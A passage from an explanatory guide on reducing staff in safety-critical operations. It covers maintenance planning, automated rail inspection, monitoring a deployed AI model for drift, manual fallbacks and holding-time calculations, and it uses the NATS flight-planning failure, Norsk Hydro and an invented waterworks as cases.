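The plant had been losing money, and accounts of the disaster commonly report that the company had halved the crew on the methyl isocyanate unit and removed the maintenance supervisor from some shifts. People still dispute how the water got in. In one account, workers were flushing nearby pipes without a slip blind, a metal disc that would have kept the water out of the tank. Inserting it was a maintenance job. Union Carbide has long said that an employee deliberately connected a hose to the tank.

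Thin maintenance helped to cause the release if the first account is right, but not if the company is right. Either way, the equipment for limiting a release was out of use. How much it would have helped is uncertain, because engineers had designed the scrubber and flare for much smaller flows. A cold tank would have slowed the reaction and given the staff more time, but managers had chosen to switch the refrigeration off, so more fitters alone would not have restored it. Bhopal is therefore better evidence against running a plant with its protections disabled than for any particular size of repair team.

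### Three ways to plan maintenance

Organisations can also reduce the amount of maintenance needed. In fixed-interval maintenance, technicians service or replace a part after a set time or number of running hours. In condition-based maintenance, they wait until a measurement shows that the part is deteriorating. Reliability-centred maintenance, which airlines developed in the 1960s and 1970s, is a way of choosing the right kind of work for each possible failure.

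| Approach | Staff needed | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-interval | Steady hours that are easy to plan, some of them spent on healthy parts | Failures unrelated to age, and faults the servicing itself introduces |
| Condition-based | Fewer routine hours, but people to look after the sensors, interpret the readings and respond promptly | Sudden failures, and defects that no sensor measures |
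| Reliability-centred | Experienced staff for the initial study and its updates, usually with fewer routine hours afterwards | Failures the study left out, and changes made since |

Replacing parts at fixed intervals suits those that wear out at a predictable age, but many don't. Nowlan and Heap, two United Airlines engineers, reported in 1978 that 89% of the aircraft components they analysed would not benefit from an age limit. Replacing such parts on schedule takes technicians' time, and each replacement risks an installation error.

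Condition-based maintenance works only if technicians detect a fault early enough to repair it before the equipment fails. Suppose a pump bearing starts to vibrate six weeks before it seizes. If technicians measure the vibration every four weeks and can replace the bearing within a week of detecting the problem, they will always be in time. If a backlog delays the replacement by another two weeks, they may be too late. A company that adopts this approach to cut its repair team can therefore lose the quick response that made the approach safe.

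In a reliability-centred study, engineers ask whether anyone would notice a failure in normal running. If nobody would, the part needs a proof test. If the failure gives a warning, someone should check for it, and if it comes with age, a scheduled replacement makes sense. Technicians can leave cheap and harmless failures until they happen. Engineers have to change the design if none of these measures would prevent a dangerous failure. At the invented works, technicians would test the valve, check the bearing for vibration and leave the storeroom lamp until it failed. This is the best of the three approaches for a small team because it removes work that has no purpose. But the study depends on people who know how the equipment fails, and someone has to revise it when the equipment changes. If managers use it to justify cutting those people, nobody will be able to correct the maintenance schedule.

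### Automated track inspection

American railways are trying to replace some human inspections with measurement. Federal rules require inspectors to look over most busy track twice a week. In April 2025, the Association of American Railroads asked to reduce this to twice a month wherever a measuring vehicle also covered the track monthly (Gordon, 2025, *TGMS Waiver Petition*). These vehicles check the track's geometry, including the distance between the rails and whether the rails are level. Gordon argued that the change would find defects earlier, keep inspectors away from moving trains and free the track for traffic.

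The railways had test results to support the request. On the trial track, geometry defects per 100 miles fell from 3.08 to 0.24. Crawford (2022), a member of Congress, wrote to the regulator that Norfolk Southern had reported that its equipment, not its inspectors, found almost all the geometry defects in its trial. Gordon also quoted a court's summary that BNSF's system had identified 200 defects for each one found by inspectors.

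These results are good evidence that frequent measurement followed by repair improves track geometry, but weak evidence that fewer visual inspections are safe, because the defect rate includes only defects the vehicle can measure. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025), the safety regulator, also noted that several railways never reduced visual inspections below the legal minimum during their trials.

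Unions objected that geometry accounts for only six of the 23 types of defect that railways must look for. The vehicles can't detect broken rails, rotten ties or ground that has washed away, according to TTD's *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industry's Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections* (2025), a statement by a federation of transport unions. A group of senators wrote in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2025) that the railways had not explained how checking far less often for the other 17 types would reduce derailments.

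Automated inspection can detect six of 23 defect types, or 26%. BMWED, the track workers' union, mistakenly says that it can detect only 26% of all defects, but some types are far more common than others. The senators' objection is stronger, because reducing visual inspections from two a week to two a month increases the average time before anyone can see a defect from less than two days to more than a week.

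In December 2025 the regulator granted part of the request for five years.

| Condition | Railways' request | Regulator's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Automated inspections | Monthly | Monthly |
| Geometry defects allowed per 100 miles | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Serious geometry defects allowed per 100 miles | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| When a railway over the limit must return to the old schedule | After two months | The next inspection week |
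| Time to act on a defect | 72 hours after the test, or 48 if serious | 24 hours after notification, or at once if serious |

Returning to the old schedule automatically is a sensible safeguard, but the limits that trigger it cover only geometry defects. A growing number of rotten ties would not restore the second weekly inspection, although the regulator can suspend the waiver for other safety concerns. The 24 hours also start only after a qualified person has checked the vehicle's data. The regulator wants this check done without unreasonable delay but sets no specific deadline, so a railway with too few reviewers could be slow to act and still meet the 24-hour limit.

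Union Pacific and BNSF began using the waiver in spring 2026. According to BMWED's *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026), inspectors found about 3,573 defects in the first month and the automated systems found about 454. BNSF left more than 1,000 miles untested. Three of Union Pacific's routes exceeded the limit for serious defects, and three trains derailed on its waiver track in just over a month.

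The union's count and the railways' 200-to-1 claim could both be true, although the union presents its count as a refutation. The union counts every kind of defect, while the railways count the kinds the machines are built to find. In an earlier set of BNSF figures that the union published, inspectors found 7,142 defects, including 156 geometry defects, and the machines found 719 defects. If all 719 were geometry defects, the machines found 82% of the geometry defects and 9% of the total. However, inspectors found at least 42 serious geometry defects and the machines only ten, which counts against the railways' claim. Inspectors also pass over the track several times for each run of the machine, so a fair comparison would send both over the same track on the same day. The union doesn't give the causes of the derailments or a figure for the same routes before the waiver.

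At the end of October 2026, the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reported that the waiver had covered the railway's line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, since August. Two trains have derailed near the town since then. Norfolk Southern says it has not reduced visual inspections in the region and uses the machines as a supplement. If so, the waiver didn't cause those derailments. The regulator will consider further reductions after the first year. A bill before Congress, the Secure Tracks Act, would instead write the twice-weekly inspections into law.

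Scheduled inspections are not always careful either. In 2021 an Amtrak train derailed near Joplin, Montana, killing three passengers. Federal investigators concluded that the track inspector had probably missed defects because of his workload, according to The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*. Gordon expects railways to send inspectors where the data suggest trouble. If they do, and each inspector has less track to cover, one careful inspection a week could be better than two rushed ones. If they cut inspectors' jobs instead, the 17 other types of defect will get less attention.

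### Looking after a deployed AI system

An AI system can start to perform worse even if nobody changes it. Suppose the company that owns the invented waterworks uses a language model to sort customers' messages and send reports of odd-tasting water to the control room. The model works well while customers write emails. Then the company opens a chat service, where messages are short and full of slang, and the model starts filing some of the reports under billing. Engineers call this drift, meaning that the system's inputs, or the right answers to them, now differ from those it was built and tested on.

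Finding drift takes people who can recognise a wrong answer. If 2% of the model's decisions are wrong, a monthly sample of 100 will contain two errors on average. If the error rate doubles, the sample will contain about four, but four or more will also turn up in about one month out of seven when the rate has not changed. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 errors before the change and 40 after, a difference that is hard to mistake for chance. Checking 1,000 messages at three minutes each takes 50 hours a month, and planners who treat the system as finished once it is running will not budget for that work.

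The model underneath a product can also change. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions about whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. Those versions are long out of date, but a product built on the March version could have broken in June without any change to its own code. A company can often keep using a fixed version until the provider withdraws it, but then has to switch by the provider's deadline. Someone needs time to run a set of past cases with known answers through the new model and study the differences, because a model that is better on average may still be worse at the one task that matters to the waterworks.

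Monitoring rules need owners as well. Suppose an engineer at the invented company writes a rule that alerts the control room when more than ten customers complain about the taste in one day. She leaves, and a year later a colleague renames the complaint category. Because the rule still looks for the old name, it counts zero complaints every day and never raises an alert, which makes the dashboard look healthier than before.

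As a rough estimate from the proof-test formula, such a rule will be out of action about 21% of the time if it breaks silently once every two years and someone tests it yearly. This falls to about 0.5% if the company sends a made-up complaint through the system every week and confirms that the alert arrives. Software can send the complaint automatically, so frequent testing takes much less work than it does for a valve. The company should also run the test after every change, because software mostly breaks when somebody changes it.

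Each alert rule should be assigned to a job position, so that it passes to the next employee automatically, and should come with a note explaining why its threshold was chosen and what to do when the alert arrives. Before an engineer leaves, a manager can list the rules that only that person understands and have a colleague change one of them without help. An AI agent could write much of the documentation and run the tests. If a model sorts the messages, a person should still read some of them so that the model isn't the only check on its own work.

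## Keeping a manual fallback that works

Maintenance makes failures rarer, but the controller at the invented waterworks will eventually break down and stay down until a technician can get a new part. Until then, the town's water supply will depend on how much the staff can produce by hand and how long the stored water lasts.

### What to keep running

A plan for manual operation has to specify which services will continue, at what rate, for how long and who will run them. Much of what the automation does can usually be postponed.

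| Task at the invented works | While the controller is down | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Pump and chlorinate water | Continue at 200 cubic metres an hour instead of 500 | Two people at all times |
| Measure chlorine | Test by hand every 30 minutes instead of continuously | The same two |
| Clean filters | Postpone for a day | The day shift |
| Write the daily report | Stop | Nobody |

The length of the outage depends mainly on repairs. If a new controller takes three days to arrive, keeping two people on duty at all times requires 144 hours of work. The five current operators could cover that by working about 29 hours each. After the proposed cut, two and a half operators and the on-call engineer would have to average 41 hours each. The cut would therefore weaken the manual fallback as well as night monitoring.

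Managers may plan to borrow staff from a neighbouring works. This is reasonable when a part breaks, but not when a software update is faulty, because the same update could leave the neighbours running their own pumps by hand.

### How long the stored water lasts

The holding time is how long a service can continue on what it has stored plus what people can produce by hand:

holding time = stored buffer ÷ (demand − manual capacity)

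Suppose the works stores 4,000 cubic metres of treated water and customers use 500 an hour. With 200 an hour produced by hand, the water lasts about 13 hours:

4,000 ÷ (500 − 200) ≈ 13.3 hours

Without any manual production it would last eight hours, so the two people gain the town a little over five.

This assumes that they start at once. Until they arrive and get the pumps going, the tank drains at the full 500 an hour. If that takes two hours, they start with 3,000 cubic metres, and the holding time falls to 12 hours:

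2 + (4,000 − 2 × 500) ÷ (500 − 200) = 12 hours

Each hour of delay costs 40 minutes of holding time. A crew that takes eight hours to assemble arrives at an empty tank.

| Situation | Holding time |
|---|---|
| Full tank, crew starts at once | 13 hours |
| Full tank, crew starts after two hours | 12 hours |
| Half-full tank, crew starts after two hours | 5 hours |
| Full tank, a third person raises output to 300 an hour | 20 hours |
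| Full tank, customers cut their use to 300 an hour | 40 hours |

In the last two rows the crew also starts at once. Asking customers to use less helps most because it brings demand close to what the crew can produce. If customers used only 200 an hour, the tank would stop falling.

Planners can also turn the formula round to find out how much people would have to produce by hand to get through a given outage:

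manual capacity needed = demand − stored buffer ÷ length of outage

Manual output must reach 333 cubic metres an hour during a 24-hour outage and 444 during a three-day outage, which is nearly normal output. Doubling the tank size would only reduce the three-day figure to 389. Storage suits short outages, but for long ones the works needs more manual capacity or a rationing plan.

The tank is also vulnerable after the repair. If the automated plant can produce at most 600 cubic metres an hour, it has only 100 an hour to spare, and refilling an empty tank takes 40 hours. A second failure during that time would leave the staff with much less than 13 hours.

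In an office, the buffer is the amount of work that can safely wait. Suppose the language model that sorts customers' messages for the waterworks stops working. Customers send 1,200 messages a day and staff can sort 400, so the backlog grows by 800 a day. If the company can tolerate a backlog of 2,400, it has three days. But a report of odd-tasting water could sit unread for most of that time, so staff should search new messages for words like "taste" and "smell" before sorting the rest.

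### When nobody can do it by hand

Some work can't be done manually at any realistic level of staffing. A bank can't have people check thousands of card payments a second for fraud. In such cases, the fallback has to be a safe stop or a second system that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses.

A shutdown may be safe only for a while. The invented works can shut down for eight hours without harming anyone, but after that the town has no water for drinking or fighting fires. An aluminium smelter has even less time, because the metal in its cells begins to freeze after a few hours without power.

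As a second system, the works could install a simple pump that adds a fixed dose of chlorine, with its own power supply and no software. It would waste some chlorine when demand was low, but a bad update to the controller could not disable it. Someone would still have to test it, and the operators would need to know how to switch to it.

### What happens to unused skills

The figure of 200 cubic metres an hour is an estimate until somebody tests it. Operators who could once achieve it may have lost the ability, as Bainbridge warned, and studies of airline pilots suggest which skills they are most likely to lose.

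Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 working airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with various parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Only two ever practised flying with both the autopilot and the display that shows a pilot how to steer switched off, but all 16 pilots were tested this way and their handling of the aircraft was still fairly good. On arrival, they strayed off one of 48 assigned courses and missed five of 48 assigned altitudes, compared with one missed altitude on autopilot. The differences between the levels of automation on arrival could have been due to chance.

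The pilots had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. The researchers took away the computer that follows the planned route and had the pilots navigate with older radio equipment, which none of them practised using. Nearly all could still operate it, but seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no serious navigation errors.

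The researchers also disabled the warning system and made some instruments give false readings. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but 12 of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, and 15 came close to a stall when the airspeed readings were false. Pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

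The study can't show how much skill these pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them before they began using automation, and there was no comparison group that flew without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. This fits the idea that following the automation closely keeps a pilot's skills fresh, but some pilots may be less attentive at everything. For a waterworks, the lesson is to practise working out what the plant is doing as well as turning the valves.

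### Colonoscopy with and without AI

A more recent study suggests that people's skills could decline within months. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and then switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

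Before the centres adopted AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After the centres adopted it, doctors found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each examination took. The patients were also somewhat different, although adjusting for age and sex changed the result little. The study had no comparison group of centres that worked without AI over the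 same months.

The examinations with AI give another reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, below the 28.4% from before AI arrived. If the doctors had lost only the ability to work without help, they should have done at least as well with AI as they had before. The difference could be due to chance, but a busier clinic or a change in patients would explain it as well as a loss of skill would. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

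Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the AI and became less motivated and focused without it. That seems more likely than forgetting, since the doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience and the study covered only a few months. If so, extra practice might not help much. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more studies were needed and that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

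### How often to practise

The best-known evidence on how quickly flying skills fade comes from a 1971 experiment described by Casner and colleagues. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, stopped all their flying for four months and then tested them again. The trainees could still scan the instruments and work the controls, but they were significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the steps. American rules reflect a similar distinction. Pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by sight, but they can go only six months and still fly on instruments.

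Other skills may last longer. In 2011, Boet and colleagues reported that doctors retained their skill in a complex emergency procedure for at least a year after a single simulator session. Retention probably depends on how well people learned the skill, how many decisions it involves and whether their normal work uses any part of it.

None of this establishes how often a waterworks should practice manual operation. It could start with practice every three months, record how quickly and accurately each person works, and lengthen the interval for tasks that people still do well. It should test people on diagnosing faults more often than on turning valves.

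### Britain's air traffic control failure

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year, the system that processes flight plans for British air traffic control stopped working. The regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), appointed an independent panel, whose findings are in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). NATS is the company that controls aircraft over the United Kingdom.

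The cause was a valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France, which share the three-letter code DVL. When the software searched for the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace, it matched Deauville to the entry for Devil's Lake, so the flight appeared to leave Britain before it arrived. The software treated this as a serious error and shut itself down to avoid sending false data to controllers.

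A backup took over immediately. It had its own hardware, power supply and equipment room, but it ran the same software, received the same flight plan and shut down too. All of this took about 20 seconds.

NATS then had four hours of flight data in its main computer, and staff could enter more by hand. They could enter about 60 plans an hour, while the automated system processed 700 to 800 at busy times. The control centre at Swanwick, in southern England, had seven terminals for this because staff normally corrected only the few plans that the system rejected. The other control centre, at Prestwick in Scotland, also had terminals, but its staff were not trained to enter complete plans.

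Four hours of data at 800 plans an hour is 3,200 plans, so the holding-time formula gives:

3,200 ÷ (800 − 60) ≈ 4.3 hours

Manual entry would therefore have added only about 20 minutes. In practice NATS had much less than four hours, because flight data goes out of date as aircraft change speed, height and route, and controllers need current figures. Staff spent most of their time correcting data for aircraft already in the air instead of entering new flights. NATS found in its own investigation that some employees expected flight restrictions only near the end of the four hours, while those in the control operation knew they would have to act much sooner and arranged restrictions just after two hours.

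| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:32 a.m. | Both systems stop, and staff begin entering data by hand |
| 9:06 a.m. | On-site engineers contact an on-call specialist, who starts helping remotely |
| 10:12 a.m. | They agree that he should come in |
| 11:00 a.m. | Restrictions begin, at 360 flights an hour |
| 11:47 a.m. | The specialist reaches Swanwick |
| 11:53 a.m. | NATS contacts its design expert |
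| 12:30 p.m. | The limit falls to 60 flights an hour |
| 12:32 p.m. | The stored flight data runs out |
| 12:39 p.m. | The software's supplier joins a call |
| 12:58 p.m. | The supplier explains how to isolate the faulty flight plan |
| 1:00 p.m. | The limit falls to 30 flights an hour |
| 2:27 p.m. | Automatic processing resumes |
| 6:03 p.m. | The last restrictions end |

The engineers on site at all hours each had a broad knowledge of 50 to 60 systems. The specialists who knew this system in detail worked on site on ordinary weekdays, but on public holidays they were on call at home. NATS expected them to arrive within an hour. The specialist on call that day took 95 minutes because of traffic. Only a specialist was allowed to do a full restart, which meant switching the hardware off and on, and he could not do that from home. The engineers also had difficulty verifying his login details.

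The restart he had driven in for did not work. The flight plan was still at the front of a queue, so each time the system restarted, it received the plan again and shut down. The supplier understood how the queue worked and had the answer 19 minutes after joining the call.

Access to knowledge therefore mattered more than access to the building. Automatic processing resumed 1 hour and 48 minutes after NATS reached the supplier. If NATS had called at 10:12, when the engineers had run out of remote options, the same steps would have restored processing at noon, half an hour before the stored data ran out. They might have taken a little longer, because the engineers' earlier work helped the supplier rule out other causes. NATS's procedure was to go through its own levels of expertise in turn. A small crew should have a time limit after which it calls the outside expert, even if its own people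 are still working on the fault.

### What more staff would have cost NATS

The restrictions kept aircraft safe, and the panel found no safety incidents caused by the failure. But the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and some waited days for another flight. The panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

The CAA's panel pressed NATS on whether more people could have prevented this. NATS estimated that replacing 80% of the automatic capacity would take about 200 extra staff, working around the clock in the busiest seven months, and cost £10.75 million a year. It also expected so much typing to cause more errors. The panel agreed that the extra staff were not justified. By its cost estimate, they would have to prevent a failure of this size every seven to nine years to pay for themselves.

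Keeping system specialists on site at all times would take another 102 people and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year, but the panel thought there was a case for having them on site in the busy summer months. NATS had based its engineers' hours on planned maintenance, which stops on public holidays while flights continue.

A much smaller manual fallback would have been enough. In July 2024 NATS reported that the original 2018 software would have sent the faulty plan to a person and carried on processing the others. A rewrite in 2021 left out the check that made this possible. One person can deal with a single plan by hand in a short time, while dealing with all of them takes hundreds of people. An organisation that can't run its whole service by hand should find out whether its automation can pass a single case to a person.

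### Norsk Hydro's return to paper

The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro kept going by hand for much longer. In March 2019, attackers encrypted files on thousands of its computers and demanded a ransom. Hydro refused to pay and disconnected its plants from the network. About 35,000 employees in some 40 countries had to work without their usual systems.

The smelters kept running, with more manual work than usual. The division that presses aluminium into shapes suffered most, and its output fell to about half in the first days. Workers used printed orders and set machines by hand. At some plants, retired employees came back to help because they remembered the old way of working. Restoring the systems took weeks, and the attack cost the company roughly $70 million.

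Half of normal output is far better than the roughly 8% that NATS could enter by hand. One reason is that the attack damaged computers but left the furnaces and presses intact, so people could still do the physical work. Hydro's customers could also wait for late deliveries, while a controller can't delay an aircraft in flight for days.

Hydro also still had its workforce. A company that had automated its presses and dismissed the people who used to set them could not have done the same. It also can't count on retired workers for long, because the people who retire in 20 years may never have worked without computers. Hydro's experience is good evidence that manual working can save a large company, but it only weakly supports the same conclusion for a company with a much smaller crew.

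### Running a drill with the real crew

An interim report on the NATS failure found no sign that airlines, airports and air traffic control had ever rehearsed together for such an incident, according to the Jersey Evening Post. During the failure, NATS's telephone conference system could not handle the number of callers. The CAA's panel thought realistic testing should have revealed this beforehand, and recommended regular rehearsals across the industry.

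A drill at the invented works should use whoever is on duty or on call that night. If managers announce the date, people will stay near their phones, read the instructions and perhaps bring in a colleague. The works can choose a night at random and tell only an observer, who might start the drill at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. Anyone ill or on leave does not take part. The crew should also work without the network, as Hydro's did, so the phone numbers and instructions need to be on paper.

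The observer keeps the drill safe. The tank should be full, and the controller should be ready to take over again within minutes. The crew can send the water it treats by hand to waste until tests show the dose is right. If a real alarm sounds, the observer ends the drill.

The crew then has to produce water by hand for several hours, because a crew that can start the pumps may not be able to keep them going. At least once, the drill should run through a change of shift, to find out whether a second crew exists and whether the first can explain what it has done. The observer records the times and the output, as in this invented example:

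| Measure | Plan | Drill |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer answers the phone | 2 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Second person agrees to come | 15 minutes | 50 minutes, after two others did not answer |
| Pumps running by hand | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| Output by hand | 200 cubic metres an hour | 150 cubic metres an hour |
| Holding time with a full tank | 12 hours | 10 hours |

The works loses two hours to these results combined, though none of them looks disastrous alone. If the plan relied on a new part arriving within 11 hours, it would fail.

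Each drill should use a different failure, and the crew should have to find the fault themselves. If the failure is always the same, the crew will learn to handle that one, and the pilots' results suggest that this may not help with others. One drill could begin with a dead controller and the next with a chlorine sensor that reads normal when the dose is wrong.

Drills also have to reach every operator. With five operators and two in each drill, a yearly drill means each person practices only once every two and a half years. Five drills a year would give everyone a turn about every six months. If each drill takes four hours and involves two operators and an observer, they take 60 staff hours a year, or about $3,400 in wages.

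One good drill is weak evidence about the next emergency. If the on-call engineer arrives in time on four nights out of five, three drills in a row will still go well about half the time:

0.8³ ≈ 0.51

The works can get more evidence with little effort by phoning the on-call engineer on random nights and recording how long it takes to get an answer, where the engineer is and whether the remote login works. The engineer needs to drive to the works after only some of these calls.

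Someone who did not take part should confirm that the controller is back in automatic and every valve is in its normal position, as after a proof test. The managers should then replace the old estimates in the plan with the measured times and output. If the holding time is now shorter than the likely repair time, they need more people within reach, more stored water or a second system before they cut the night post.

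## Making the cut in stages and reversing it

Suppose the invented waterworks has added an hour of storage, so the on-call engineer's 57-minute response fits within a 90-minute window, and its drills have gone well. It is still safer for the managers to make the cut in steps they can undo than to dismiss all the night operators at once and wait to see whether anything goes wrong. Serious failures are so rare that they might wait for decades, and by then nobody who had run the works at night would be left.

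### Before anyone leaves

HSE's *Organisational change and major accident hazards* (2003) gives a procedure for making such cuts. HSE had found that companies often examined changes to their organisation less thoroughly than changes to their equipment. In 1992, workers at the Hickson & Welch chemical works in Castleford, England, were cleaning a vessel that contained potentially unstable sludge when a fire killed five employees. After a reorganisation, inexperienced team leaders had arranged the job, and their manager was overworked.

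A company can overlook an organisational change that results from new technology. For example, it may check a new controller under its engineering procedures without examining the jobs the controller alters. The Energy Institute's *Managing major accident hazard risks (people, plant and environment) during organisational change* (2020) therefore covers such changes as well as planned reorganisations.

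Managers should first record the staffing baseline, which HSE wants to list each person's tasks, the time and skills those tasks need, and any role the person has in an emergency. Managers then match every task to somebody in the new organisation and look for tasks that nobody has taken over or that one person would have to do at the same time. At the invented works, the night operator may let in a chemical delivery at 5 a.m. and notice when a pump sounds wrong. The delivery can move to the day shift, but no job description mentions listening to the pumps, so managers may overlook it.

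HSE warns that sites depend on unwritten knowledge and working relationships, and suggests recording them while staff help to map the tasks. Staff who expect to lose their jobs may exaggerate their duties or say very little. Managers who want the savings aren't objective either, so HSE recommends that independent experts review the plan.

The managers then use Brabazon and Conlin's method to test whether the planned crew could handle serious incidents. HSE's *Why is organisational change an issue?* calls this guidance essential for assessing staffing before and after a change. If a contractor will take over some of the work, the company must also keep someone who can judge whether the contractor does it properly.

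### Running the smaller crew while the old one is available

The invented works could make its cut like this:

| Stage | When | At night | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Three months before the trial | Operator on site, as now | The works has figures for every warning sign |
| Shadow | Months 1 to 3 | Engineer responds to planted faults while the operator watches | Engineer deals with every fault in time |
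| Trial | Months 4 to 6 | Nobody on site; the operators work days and can return the next night | No warning sign passes its limit |
| Review | End of month 6 | As in the trial | An independent assessor repeats the crew test |
| Cut | From month 7 | Nobody on site; the works removes one post at a time | A second review at 12 months finds no new problems |

During the shadow stage, the operator still responds at once to any real alarm and logs all other work done that night. Clearing a filter before it blocks, for example, prevents an alarm that would wake the engineer. If the log contains a job that nobody has planned for, the managers need to assign it before the trial begins.

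The works would spend $125,000 over the six months on staff it hopes not to need. Some of that would pay for necessary work, because cutting a workforce usually creates more work at first, as HSE points out. Somebody has to write new procedures, train the remaining staff and cover for them during the training. A company that dismisses people on the first day has to do all this with the smaller crew.

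HSE also advises against making too many changes at once. If the works replaced its controller and changed its shifts during the trial, the managers could not tell which change had caused a rise in alarms.

The second review is necessary because, according to HSE, problems may take six months to a year to appear. At the invented works, technicians test the shut-off valve once a year, so the six-month trial could end before the smaller crew has done it. A trial from April to September also wouldn't show how long the engineer takes to drive in on an icy road.

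### Why a quiet trial proves little

Overdoses happen at the invented works 0.1 times a year. The chance that a six-month trial includes even one is about 5%:

1 − e^(−0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.05

Half of those would fall during the day, when the cut makes no difference. The managers should therefore expect a quiet six months whether or not the new arrangement is safe.

Suppose managers think it equally likely that the smaller crew would miss an overdose once in 20 years or once in 100. A six-month trial has a 97.5% chance of passing without a missed overdose in the first case and a 99.5% chance in the second. If none is missed, the probability of the worse case falls from 50% to 49.5%.

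To show with 95% confidence that serious events happen less than 0.1 times a year, the works would need about 30 years without one:

e^(−0.1 × 30) ≈ 0.05

Eight similar works could together collect 30 years of experience in less than four years, but only if all eight made the same cut and had much the same equipment. Their managers would also have to accept the risk at all eight during that time.

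Planted faults provide evidence much sooner. Planting one on a random night each week gives 26 tests in six months. That is close to the 29 successes in a row needed to show that the engineer misses fewer than one in ten. These tests don't show how often real overdoses happen, and they don't cover failures nobody thought of. People may also respond faster during a trial because they know managers are watching, so the tests should continue after the cut. The works should also hold at least one drill in manual operation with only the smaller crew.

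### Signs that restore posts

Managers should choose the warning signs and their limits before the trial starts, because later they will have savings to defend. HSE wants companies to start measuring before the change, so that they have a baseline, and to favour signs that show weakening control before anyone is hurt. Wright and King suggest several, including the proportion of staff who work more than 48 hours a week. The limits below are invented.

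| Sign | Before the trial | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtime | Nobody works over 48 hours a week | Anyone does so two weeks in a row | Bring in cover and stop further cuts |
| Overdue tests | None | A test of the valve or a chlorine sensor is two weeks late | Operator returns at night until a technician has done the test |
| Time to answer a night alarm | 2 minutes | Over 10 minutes twice in a month | Operator returns at night until managers have fixed the cause |
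| Unfilled baseline posts | None | One stays empty for a month | Operator returns at night until someone fills it |
| Near misses | One a month | Ten in six months | Operator returns at night and managers review the cut |

The limits should leave time to act. With the extra storage, the engineer has 33 minutes to spare, so taking 11 minutes to answer an alarm would use up nine of them without endangering anyone.

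Wright and King also suggest a target such as filling 90% of the baseline posts, which allows for turnover and for people still in training. That can work at a site with 200 posts, but the invented works has only five operators and one engineer, so a single vacancy lowers the figure to 83%. A small site should count the empty posts instead.

Near misses are the hardest of these signs to interpret. With nobody on site at night, fewer people can notice a near miss, so reports may fall even if the danger rises. The works should also count events that its equipment records automatically, such as chlorine readings outside the normal range.

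The count also varies by chance. If near misses still average one a month, the works has about an 8% chance of recording ten or more in six months. If the true rate has doubled, the chance is about 76%, so the limit would miss a doubling about one time in four. A lower limit would miss fewer doublings but bring the operator back more often when the rate had not risen. Each month of night cover costs about $21,000, which the works can afford occasionally.

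A rule to restore posts is useful only if someone can carry it out. Managers should set aside money for the extra wages and name a person who can call the operator back without having to argue for the budget first. Ideally, this person's bonus doesn't depend on the savings. HSE tells companies to be ready to reverse a decision "however uncomfortable this might be", which is easier when people have agreed to the rule beforehand.

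### If the operators have already gone

Managers can change a shift pattern back in a day, but they can't quickly replace somebody who knew the plant. After the proposed cut, two and a half operators would remain at the invented works. To staff the old seat around the clock, they would each have to average 67 hours a week. Even if the engineer took full shifts, the average would be 48 hours, and nobody would be left on call.

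Suppose the works needs three months to hire new operators and six to train them. If the cut turns out to add $200,000 a year in losses, as originally estimated, the works would lose an average of $150,000 before the new operators could work alone. If the former night operators were still on the day shift, they could return to nights within a week, and the loss would be about $4,000.

The works can keep some of this flexibility after the trial. It could move operators to maintenance jobs and give each of them one control-room shift a month, or pay a recently retired operator to stay qualified. Both options cost money, but a list of former employees' phone numbers is a poor substitute because skills fade without practice.

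Cutting posts only when people leave voluntarily avoids dismissals, but managers don't choose which skills they lose. If the next person to resign is the only one who can test the shut-off valve, the works should fill that post and wait for another vacancy. A site can also lose knowledge as its workforce ages, even if nobody reorganises anything, so HSE counts ageing as an organisational change.

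### Companies that changed course

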